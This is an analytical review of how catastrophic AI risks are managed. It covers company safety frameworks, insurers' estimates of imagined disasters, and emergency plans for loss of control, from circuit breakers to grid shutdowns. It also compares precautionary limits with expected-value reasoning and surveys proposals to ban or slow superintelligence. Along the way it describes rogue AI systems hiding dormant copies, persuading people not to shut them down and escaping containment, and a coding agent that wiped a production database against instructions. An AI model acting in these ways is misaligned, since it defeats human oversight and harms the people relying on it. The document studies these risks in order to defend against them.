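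General safeguards also help only if a company has switched them on, and many frameworks require the stronger ones only after a model crosses a threshold for a listed danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe the company could reasonably foresee. A good argument for this approach is that abilities tend to improve together, so a model with a dangerous ability that nobody listed will probably have crossed a listed threshold as well.

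Collman and colleagues use the same correlation against the companies. If a model crosses a listed threshold, it may have gained unlisted abilities too, and safeguards aimed at the listed one may not cover them. Both arguments seem right, so protection against unlisted abilities depends a lot on how the company responds when a model crosses a threshold. Training the model to refuse questions about biological weapons would do nothing about an unlisted ability to disrupt financial markets. Keeping the model on an isolated network would limit both risks, at least until the company released it.

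Kolt advises regulators to use varied measures whose failures are uncorrelated, keep trying new ones, and give worst-case outcomes more weight when comparing costs and benefits. If every safeguard relies on the same list of risks, a single omission can defeat them all.

### Imagined disasters and insurers' estimates

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to identify more potential catastrophes and quantify them. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on history consider only the first group. Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Carpenter and colleagues recommend continually imagining new catastrophes, so that they move from the third group to the second.

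An agency would write a detailed story about a catastrophe. Experienced insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their figures with data on real events, publish the result and start on another story. The model for this is an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta.

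In the paper, λ is the expected number of events per year and ξ is the average loss from each, so the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. In an invented example, underwriters expect an AI-assisted attack on a power grid once every 200 years, at a cost of $40 billion. The expected loss is 0.005 × $40 billion, or $200 million a year. If every such attack cost exactly $40 billion, the standard deviation of the annual loss would be √λ × ξ, or about $2.8 billion, which is 14 times the average. Nearly every year would bring no loss, and budgeting for the average would be poor preparation for a year with a $40 billion attack.

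An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically might still allow for a fraction π of this risk, and would then underestimate the annual loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 0.3, the shortfall is $140 million. The paper's proof that speculation removes this error assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that loss estimates for an event that hasn't happened can't be checked against reality.

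Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is the best part of the design. A vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is, but a sceptical underwriter can give it a very low probability. This would counter exaggerated fears as well as complacency. If the underwriters are frightened too, though, their estimates could lead a regulator to ban something harmless.

The terrorism programme is a weaker precedent than it seems, because insurers mainly estimate losses under it, not probabilities. They know what buildings in Atlanta are worth and what medical care costs, but nobody has comparable data on how often an AI system might escape human control. The scenarios also have to describe separate events, or adding up their expected losses would count some of the same damage twice.

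The method could be useful even if nobody trusted the probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a turning point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. For example, a writer describing how a coding agent destroys a company's customer database and every backup has to explain how the agent got permission to delete the backups. A reader at the company might realise that its own agent has the same permission, which the company could remove that afternoon.

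Publishing such stories could also give criminals ideas. An AI system trying to avoid detection might favour actions that people had not yet imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the speculation private, which would make it harder to share. However many stories the agency writes, the estimate will leave out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. They also warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

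### Bad practice or a limit of the method?

The critics mostly object to how AI companies manage risk, not to risk management itself. Collman and colleagues cite other industries as models, along with NASA, which often publishes numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would stop. SaferAI's results suggest that companies could do much better with existing methods, such as appointing a risk officer or recording surprises, which require no scientific breakthrough. The room for improvement is especially large in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied every best practice would score 75%.

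Better practice would help less with estimating risk. A framework that combined every company's best practice would still score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, which may mean that nobody has developed the necessary methods yet. Older industries developed theirs over decades, often by learning from accidents. Nuclear engineers also understand reactors well enough to rule out many kinds of failure, which AI developers can't yet do for their models.

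Part of the complaint would apply to any form of risk management, since all of them accept some residual risk and none can measure how much of it comes from events nobody has imagined. This is tolerable for most technologies because society can survive the surprise and learn from it. Collman and colleagues think superintelligence would be different and that "we address almost all catastrophic threats" would amount to losing. They want developers to prevent every catastrophic error, everywhere and indefinitely, and they don't expect today's companies to manage it. No improvement to a framework would meet that standard, so here they are objecting to building such systems at all.

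## What can be done after control is lost?

Collman and colleagues treat a catastrophic error by a superintelligence as final. Other researchers think people could recover from some of these errors if they prepared. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. None of the 2026 incidents was that serious, because the companies could still end the runs involved.

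*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what might follow a serious loss of control. Its framework depends on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". In the first case people need a plan for regaining control, while in the second only work done beforehand can help, by making recovery possible, though still extremely costly.

### Accidents and adversaries

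Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, thousands of purchasing agents at different companies might react to each other's orders and use up a region's electricity within minutes. The cause is their speed and their connections, not an attempt to escape control, so cutting the connections ends the problem. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately resists and adapts to whatever people try.

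For fast accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic stops installed in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. The stop has to be automatic because the damage may be done before people can meet to decide what to do. It can be easy to reset because the danger usually ends once the connections are cut. Like OpenAI's Control Room, a circuit breaker should be fail-safe. It also needs regular testing, as the failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September 2026 showed.

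A quick reset would be a mistake against an adversary, because the adversary could wait for it. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a series of increasingly severe measures, modelled on the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. Each step needs approval from a higher level of authority and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. This keeps the response proportionate and ensures that someone accountable has accepted the harm it will do. Circuit breakers are politically easy to adopt and could be installed now, but preparing to escalate would require legal powers like those for national security.

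Responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing. Gruetzemacher concedes that he doesn't explain how to tell, and that deeply embedded systems could behave in a coordinated way that looks hostile without any hostile aim. A sensible compromise would be to let the circuit breaker act first and delay the reset until investigators understand the cause.

### From one data centre to the power grid

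Gruetzemacher calls his emergency measures "containment", although people would impose them after a system had escaped its limits. He sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Extent | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Automatic stops, sandboxes, compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems used against it |
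| 1 | Significant parts of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, limits on computing power | Shutdown of networks and computing centres, with international help |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure very widely | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

OpenAI's shutdown of its hacking tests in July 2026 would fall into Class 0. Class 1 could mean closing whole cloud regions, cutting network connections or recalling robots. These measures work only if the AI system depends on machines that the authorities can reach, which might not be true of a system that had spread to people's own devices.

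Class 2 would itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher expects that it would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future, and would require very strong evidence and the highest political approval. He mostly rejects automatic triggers because of false alarms. A detector that was wrong on one day in a thousand would cut the power about once every three years. But he allows that a trigger with an extreme threshold might make sense if the incident could leave leaders unable to give the order.

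Gruetzemacher suggests, as a rule of thumb, using a class of restrictions once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the restrictions would. This could mean acting far too late, because the value of a shutdown depends only on the future damage it prevents. Suppose an incident has cost $1 billion, the total doubles every day, and a $64 billion shutdown would end it. Under his rule, officials would wait six days, and the incident and shutdown together would cost $128 billion, compared with $65 billion if they had acted on the first day. But on the first day, nobody could be sure that the doubling would continue, and most small incidents probably wouldn't justify a shutdown.

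### Removing the threat before lifting restrictions

Emergency restrictions can stop an AI system from acting and still not destroy it. If officials restore the networks while working copies remain, the danger returns to about its previous level, and the shutdown will have disrupted society for little benefit. The system might also have learned from its failed attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to neutralise the threat before they relax the restrictions.

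If control was lost by accident, regaining it might only require turning off whatever let the agents coordinate, then restarting them in a restricted mode for checks. An adversarial AI could leave dormant copies behind or try to persuade people not to shut it down. A lack of network activity would be weak evidence that it was gone, because a dormant copy would show no activity either.

One idea is to release a specialised AI program to hunt the rogue system. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) calls this speculative and warns that people could lose control of this program too. Gruetzemacher adds that it would probably need as much freedom as its target. The most reliable methods are to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage were nearly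 existential.

Requiring verification makes sense, but verification could account for most of the cost of a shutdown. At $10 billion a day, a shutdown would cost $30 billion if stopping the system took three days. Taking another 30 days to confirm that the system is gone would raise the total to $330 billion. Officials would have to authorise the shutdown without knowing how long verification would take.

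### Who would have to do what

Three groups of researchers published proposals in 2025 for what institutions should do before such an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), focuses on how to raise the alarm and respond. It recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, track computing resources, consider compulsory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Developers would write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare restrictions they can impose quickly. The report found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a company could detect a problem and still not know when to contact the government.

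According to Gruetzemacher's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a second RAND proposal that planning is urgent, and they outline the institutions and governance that a response would need. The proposal is a starting point for governments that have no plan.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, give more of the work to the organisations that use AI systems. Before using a system, an organisation would consider where the system will operate, which tools and resources it will have, and what it will be authorised to do. A bank that wanted a coding agent for its payment system would have to treat this as a high-stakes use, decide whether the agent needed access to the backups, and grant only the permissions its task required. The bank could do this without knowing how capable the agent was or what its goals were. Stix and colleagues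 also want emergency response plans, but they focus more than Somani and colleagues on keeping incidents small from the start.

The proposals depend on a shared definition of loss of control, which doesn't exist. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably covers this case. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition doesn't cover it, because control was easy to regain. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure based on an American threshold for national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control is worse but can still be ended, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as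 human extinction. This scale could help a government decide when to step in, but planners have few detailed cases to practise on. When Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI, they found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to weaken the limits they recommend. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a loss of control, and they think a loss of control would almost certainly happen eventually. That is true if the annual risk stays constant, since a 1% risk each year compounds to 63% over a century. But if safety work halved the risk every year from the same starting point, the total would never exceed about 2%. Delaying a disaster by a few years is therefore much more valuable if people use the time to make the systems safer.

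Some institutions have taken first steps. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA 75% for its incident procedures, far above its overall score of 16%. NVIDIA's framework describes returning to an earlier version of a model, holding safety drills and warning other developers, but much of the wording covers what a company *can* do and doesn't amount to a firm duty.

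### Noticing in time

Preparation reduces tail risk only if people notice the incident in time, officials authorise restrictions and the restrictions work. Suppose people would notice 50% of otherwise catastrophic incidents in time, officials would authorise restrictions in 50% of those cases, and the restrictions would work in 60% of the cases where they were authorised. The response would then stop 15% of these incidents. If better preparation raised the authorisation rate to 80%, the response would stop 24%. But if people noticed only 10% of incidents in time, the response would stop only about 5%, even with the higher authorisation rate.

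Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although he considers both crucial. This is a large omission because his own account of adversarial cases includes a short period when a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet spread, and responding then would be much easier than responding later.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that show how hard it is to start late. Participants, some of them current or former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. The scenario began with news of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and they had to respond without knowing who was behind it. They favoured a forceful response if China was responsible, but wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI system. They thought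 it would be very hard to do both.

A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and spread around the world. Many thought it might by then be nearly impossible to respond effectively. The late discovery was written into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how often detection would come too late. The exercises were more useful for finding measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

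Warning signs could let organisations respond sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including deception, manipulating people and secretly pursuing unwanted goals. Organisations would use them to agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. This would help most with models a developer already monitors, and much less with open-weight models.

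A gradual loss of control might never set off an alarm. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes modelling how many people and AI systems belong to the groups whose agreement settles a decision. In a simple case, if AI systems gradually replace the members of a nine-person committee that decides by majority vote, the people can outvote them until the fifth replacement, which may look no more important than the fourth. Gruetzemacher classes slow dependence on AI as an accident, but a circuit breaker is poorly suited to it because nothing happens suddenly enough to trip one. People would have to track who actually makes decisions and keep the skills to take over.

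### Making a shutdown bearable

Even with early warning, officials might refuse to shut down infrastructure. Participants in the RAND exercises doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what the side effects would be. Some groups also worried that government requirements for shutdown switches in many products could create security and civil rights problems.

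Gruetzemacher replies that governments can make the decision easier by ensuring that people have enough food, medicine and backup power, so that a shutdown does less harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a threat is real, and that if it is, a shutdown would prevent $400 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $80 billion, so a shutdown costing $100 billion isn't worthwhile. It would become worthwhile if stockpiles and backup systems reduced its cost to $50 billion. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no country has acted on their findings.

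This is probably the most persuasive part of his framework. The same supplies would help after an earthquake or an ordinary blackout, so governments could justify them without agreeing about the danger from AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, in which case resilience measures would be used regularly. But a month's supply of medicine wouldn't cover a shutdown that took three months to verify. Making shutdowns less disruptive would also tempt officials to act on weaker evidence, so false alarms might become more common.

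Gruetzemacher also hopes that resilience would deter hostile AI systems by making a takeover less likely to succeed. Deterrence seems much less dependable because it assumes that the system judges its chances accurately and would rather wait than fail. But he acknowledges that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks.

### Losses that allow no response

Stix and colleagues write that a strict loss of control leaves "no scope left for action". Gruetzemacher agrees that a response plan is pointless in such cases, so he wants to make fewer of them possible. He suggests that robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation. People could also keep the ability to switch off power stations by hand, with two people needed for a restart. He bases this on the RAND argument that physical and mathematical limits apply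 even to a superintelligence.

Experts would need a complete list of the conditions that keep recovery possible to be confident in this approach. The list could be incomplete for the same reasons as a company's list of dangers. Gruetzemacher says experts would also have to keep updating it, and he isn't sure which organisation could manage the work. Many of the measures would achieve little if only one country adopted them, and he considers the lack of a plan for international coordination one of his framework's most significant limitations.

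Stopping the AI system may not stop the harm. Two of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found involve engineered pandemics. Cutting the power might disable the system that designed the disease, but the disease would keep spreading, and hospitals would have to treat patients without electricity.

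## When should a fixed limit override a risk estimate?

If the worst losses would be irreparable, people have to decide beforehand how much to give up to avoid them. A fixed limit applies regardless of the current risk estimate, so it sometimes forbids things that people would allow based on the estimate alone. Whether that is sensible depends on how people make the decision. Expected-value reasoning compares what people give up under a limit with the harm it is likely to prevent, while the precautionary principle rules out certain risks however unlikely the harm seems.

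### Weighing the cost of a limit

Under expected-value reasoning, a limit is worth having if

p × r × H > C,

where p is the probability of a catastrophe without the limit, r is the fraction of that risk the limit removes, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the limit.

Suppose a company wants to connect a powerful new AI system to the internet, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Keeping the system isolated would remove all the risk, so r is 1, but it would cost $10 billion in lost benefits.

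| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm averted by isolation | Cost of isolation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $10 billion | Connect |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | Connect |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $10 billion | Isolate |

The chance that a safety argument is flawed can determine whether the company should connect the system, because the break-even risk is one in a thousand. Suppose the company's engineers are 90% sure that the risk is one in a million, but think there is a 10% chance that their analysis is wrong and the risk is one in a hundred. The average risk is then about one in a thousand, so they have no good case for connecting the system, even though they are fairly confident that it is harmless. If they were 99% sure, the expected harm would fall to about $1 billion and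 they would have a good case.

A temporary limit might do better than either choice. If isolating the system for a year cost $1 billion and reliably revealed which estimate was right, there would be a 10% chance that the company then had to keep it isolated at a cost of $10 billion. The total expected cost would be about $2 billion. But this works only if the company learns something during the year.

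Expected-value reasoning can also justify very strict precautions. US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. At $10 million each, eight billion deaths would be a harm of $80,000 trillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance of that would justify spending $80 billion to prevent it. The $80,000 trillion total is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year and shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows that the result can depend as much on how people value the harm as on its probability.

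### Refusing to gamble with ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), argues against this kind of calculation when an action might cause ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. Under its version of the precautionary principle, nobody should take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and the people who propose it have to provide the evidence. For other risks, including serious local ones, the paper recommends ordinary risk management.

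Their main argument is that small risks add up when repeated. A single one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin may look acceptable, but the reasoning that justified it would also justify the next one. If each is accepted, the total probability of ruin reaches 26% after 3,000 such risks and keeps climbing towards certainty, as it does with a constant yearly risk of losing control. This applies fairly directly to companies that release new models every few months, unless each release is sufficiently safer than the last.

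Taleb and his co-authors also argue, less convincingly, that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. This would make a one-in-a-million risk of ruin exactly as bad as a one-in-a-hundred risk, and almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster. They reply that some risks are practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over billions of years, but powerful AI systems have no such record. It would be more workable to minimise the probability of ruin first, and to consider ordinary harms only when the options are about equally likely to cause ruin.

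They argue more convincingly that distrust of a scientific model should make people more cautious, because an unreliable model leaves a wider range of possible outcomes, including ruinous ones. People who distrust a model often conclude instead that they can ignore its warnings. The argument for caution applies to the engineers in the example above, since nearly all of their expected harm comes from the 10% chance that their analysis is wrong.

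The principle covers only ruin, and Taleb and colleagues decide which risks qualify by asking whether the harm could spread without limit. They leave small amounts of nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis, because experts have studied its dangers extensively and an accident would be local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and then can't be recalled. By the same test, an agent that wiped one bank's payment records would do local damage, and the bank could rely on risk estimates. An AI system that could copy itself across the world's networks and resist removal would be much closer to ruin. For a system that might cause extinction, the principle would require isolation even at a probability of one in a million, the top row of the table.

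### When every option is dangerous

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that a strong version of it gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing (Sunstein, 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). Long safety trials protect patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power prevents reactor accidents but probably increases fossil fuel use. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people, and it isn't clear that the radiation they avoided would have done more harm than the anxiety, depression and suicides that followed the move.

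Delaying an AI system can also cause serious harm. After a year's delay, researchers might find a treatment a year later, or security holes that the model would have found might stay open. If developers had to prove that a choice could not cause serious harm before making it, they could neither release a model nor withhold it.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A delayed drug can lead to many deaths, but it can't end humanity, so a person who cares above all about avoiding ruin still knows what to do. This reply answers most of Sunstein's examples, but it fails if delay also carries a risk of ruin, as companies claim when they say a pause would let someone more reckless take the lead. The principle then can't simply forbid the dangerous option, because both options are dangerous, and choosing between them requires the probability estimates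 that the principle was meant to do without.

The two sides also disagree about where the boundary lies. Both discuss golden rice, a crop genetically modified to provide vitamin A. Sunstein says a strict rule might sacrifice its possible benefits in poor countries. Taleb and his co-authors compare the appeal to hunger with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that vitamin supplements are a safer alternative. They reach this view because they have already classed modified crops as a threat to the whole system. Someone who considers that threat far-fetched would reach Sunstein's conclusion. The precautionary principle can't settle whether an AI system could cause ruin, so people who disagree about that will likewise disagree about whether a fixed limit should apply.

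Sunstein accepts spending money to prevent unlikely disasters. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses slightly less on average, and a society can reasonably pay a similar premium for safety. He objects when people ignore the dangers that precautions create. A fixed limit is therefore easiest to defend where breaking it risks ruin and keeping it risks only ordinary losses.

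### Barriers that an estimate can't remove

Nuclear regulators combine fixed limits with risk estimates. An American power reactor must have several physical barriers between its fuel and the public, including the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and usually a thick containment building. Engineers also estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the core. When an operator asks to change a plant's safety arrangements, Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance generally calls for evidence both that any increase in estimated risk is small and that layered barriers and safety margins remain. So an operator can't remove the containment building just because it calculates that an accident is very unlikely.

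The barriers and the estimates protect against different mistakes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, equipment faults and human errors led to a partial meltdown, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the backup power at several reactors, and the required barriers didn't withstand this common-cause failure. Better estimates of large tsunamis could have shown that the site needed more protection. Risk estimates therefore help show where to add safeguards, even when regulators don't let operators use them to justify removing certain barriers.

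AI companies could adopt the same rule, for example by requiring a central halt system regardless of test results. Requiring isolation would be harder, because isolating an AI agent blocks much of the work customers pay for, while a containment building doesn't stop a power plant from delivering electricity. A nuclear-style rule for agents would therefore probably have to cover only a few specific powers, such as deleting backups or copying model weights, and leave the rest to risk management.

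### Containment as one part of a risk model

Fault trees, a standard tool in nuclear safety, start from a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and takes control from humanity. For this to end in catastrophe, six conditions must all hold:

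1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build an AI that can begin the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

They use "containment" broadly, to include limits on self-improvement and other AI systems that keep the first one in check. They assign no probabilities to the six conditions because they consider many of them too uncertain. Even without probabilities, since all six conditions are necessary, making any one of them impossible would prevent this kind of catastrophe, even if nobody knew anything about the other five. A ban on superintelligence is an attempt to make condition 2 impossible, and perfect containment would make condition 3 impossible.

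Imperfect containment still reduces the total risk in proportion to how often it works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other five conditions all hold, and containment would then fail half the time. The risk is 10%. If containment failed only a tenth of the time, the risk would be 2%. The failure rate must be the rate for an AI that has unsafe goals and that nothing deters. Such an AI would probably try hardest to escape, so a rate measured on cooperative models would be too low.

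A risk estimate from such a tree can be wrong by a large factor even when every probability in it is right, because the logic connecting them may be wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail. They then explain this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping, which requires both failures. If each failure independently has a 10% chance, containment has a 19% chance of failing under "or" and a 1% chance under "and". The second reading makes more sense, since there would be no superintelligence to escape if the limits on self-improvement held.

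### A proof that only prevention works

A paper from August 2026 goes further and tries to prove that some harms require a fixed limit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the methods that banks use for credit losses to AI agents that can, for example, move money. Their model has three kinds of safeguard. Review catches harmful actions, reversibility lets staff undo them, and prevention makes certain actions impossible, for instance by never giving the agent the permission they require. The main result rests on four assumptions:

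1. The total harm is a sum of separate losses, and a given level of safeguards reduces each loss by a definite fraction.
2. Enough review or reversibility can reduce recoverable losses almost to zero.
3. Neither has any effect on irreversible catastrophes. Only prevention does, and each catastrophe costs at least a fixed amount, θ (theta).
4. The company judges its risk by the average loss in its worst cases, such as the worst 1% of sessions, and must stay within its limit under every scenario on a finite list.

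Let p be the highest probability of a catastrophe in any of the scenarios. If the company looks at the worst 1% of sessions and uses no prevention, its average loss in those sessions is at least

θ × min(1, p/0.01),

however much it spends on review and reversibility. In the paper's illustration, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions. Catastrophes therefore make up 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss there is at least about $29,500. The company's limit is $2,500, so it can't comply without prevention.

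The proof is short because it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If review can't affect irreversible harm, no amount of it will help. In practice, review can sometimes prevent such harm, since an engineer might notice that an agent is about to delete every backup and refuse permission. In a more detailed simulation in the same paper, review stopped some catastrophes, but about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still ended in one. At that rate, a company that ran a million sessions a year would have about 660. This supports a weaker practical conclusion for agents in heavy use, that good but imperfect review isn't enough if the company can't tolerate even one such loss.

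A risk estimate can be stricter than a fixed limit. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, the company had to prevent about 90% of catastrophic actions to meet a fixed limit of one catastrophe per thousand sessions, but about 99% to meet its limit on the average loss in the worst cases. Banks also use another measure, the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. In the simulation, the company could meet its $2,500 limit on this measure while the average loss in the worst 1% stayed too high. An estimate can therefore justify strong prevention, but only if it takes account of how bad the worst cases are.

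### Banning superintelligence

The proposals governments are now considering differ mainly in how much they would rely on risk estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want an international ban. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their case doesn't depend on the precautionary principle, because expected-value reasoning would also favour a ban at probabilities that high, provided the ban worked.

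ControlAI, a campaign group, argues that governments must restrict the development of superintelligence worldwide, not just its release. It opposes the idea that democracies should jointly build a superintelligence first, because it believes everyone would still cut corners to win, and a losing country would have a reason to attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage.

A public statement from October 2025 calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. This is close to the precautionary principle, since it puts the burden of proof on developers. Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, but no government has enacted a ban.

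Opponents say that nobody can define precisely where advanced AI becomes superintelligence, and that a ban would sacrifice benefits and drive research underground. If they are right, r is small and C is large in the formula above. If a ban removed only half the risk instead of all of it, the break-even probability would double. If it left the field to secret and less careful projects, r could even be negative. Supporters therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that countries could detect and stop violations.

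### Slowing development down

Many employees of AI companies want something short of a ban. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of them, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, but doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The option to slow down is valuable even to people who think the risk is low, because they might change their minds after it is too late to build the tools.

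Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals on 30 November 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing development more generally. Under these proposals, the government could block dangerous training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

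Amodei's plan combines risk estimates with a fixed limit. The power to block training depends on someone judging a particular run too risky. The waiting period is a fixed limit because it would apply however safe the new model looked. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

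Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep working with their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the waiting period alone wouldn't provide that much time.

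A limit on how companies use computing power might be one that should override a risk estimate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computers, that independent auditors check this, and that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. In their example disclosure, that share is 64%. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another faster and faster, by about a year. They think even this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to arrange something more durable.

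### What Anthropic's delay achieves

Anthropic has also slowed down on its own, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage from Amodei. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the protection of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

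Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed by the delay. They estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This is likely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all of its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

The six-week delay may still be worthwhile. The forecast concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was to be better prepared for its next model. If the security work succeeds, a more dangerous set of weights will be harder to steal, even if the capabilities appear only days later than they would have. But the delay gives governments and other companies very little extra time.

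Lifland says the AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by serious negotiations. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The pause is a fixed limit with a stated exception, and using that exception would depend on a judgement about China's intentions that could easily be wrong.

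### Building resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main case against bans and tight restrictions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They think that restricting access to powerful models is hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone exposed if a single model leaks. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws, and improve incident reporting so that governments learn what is going wrong.

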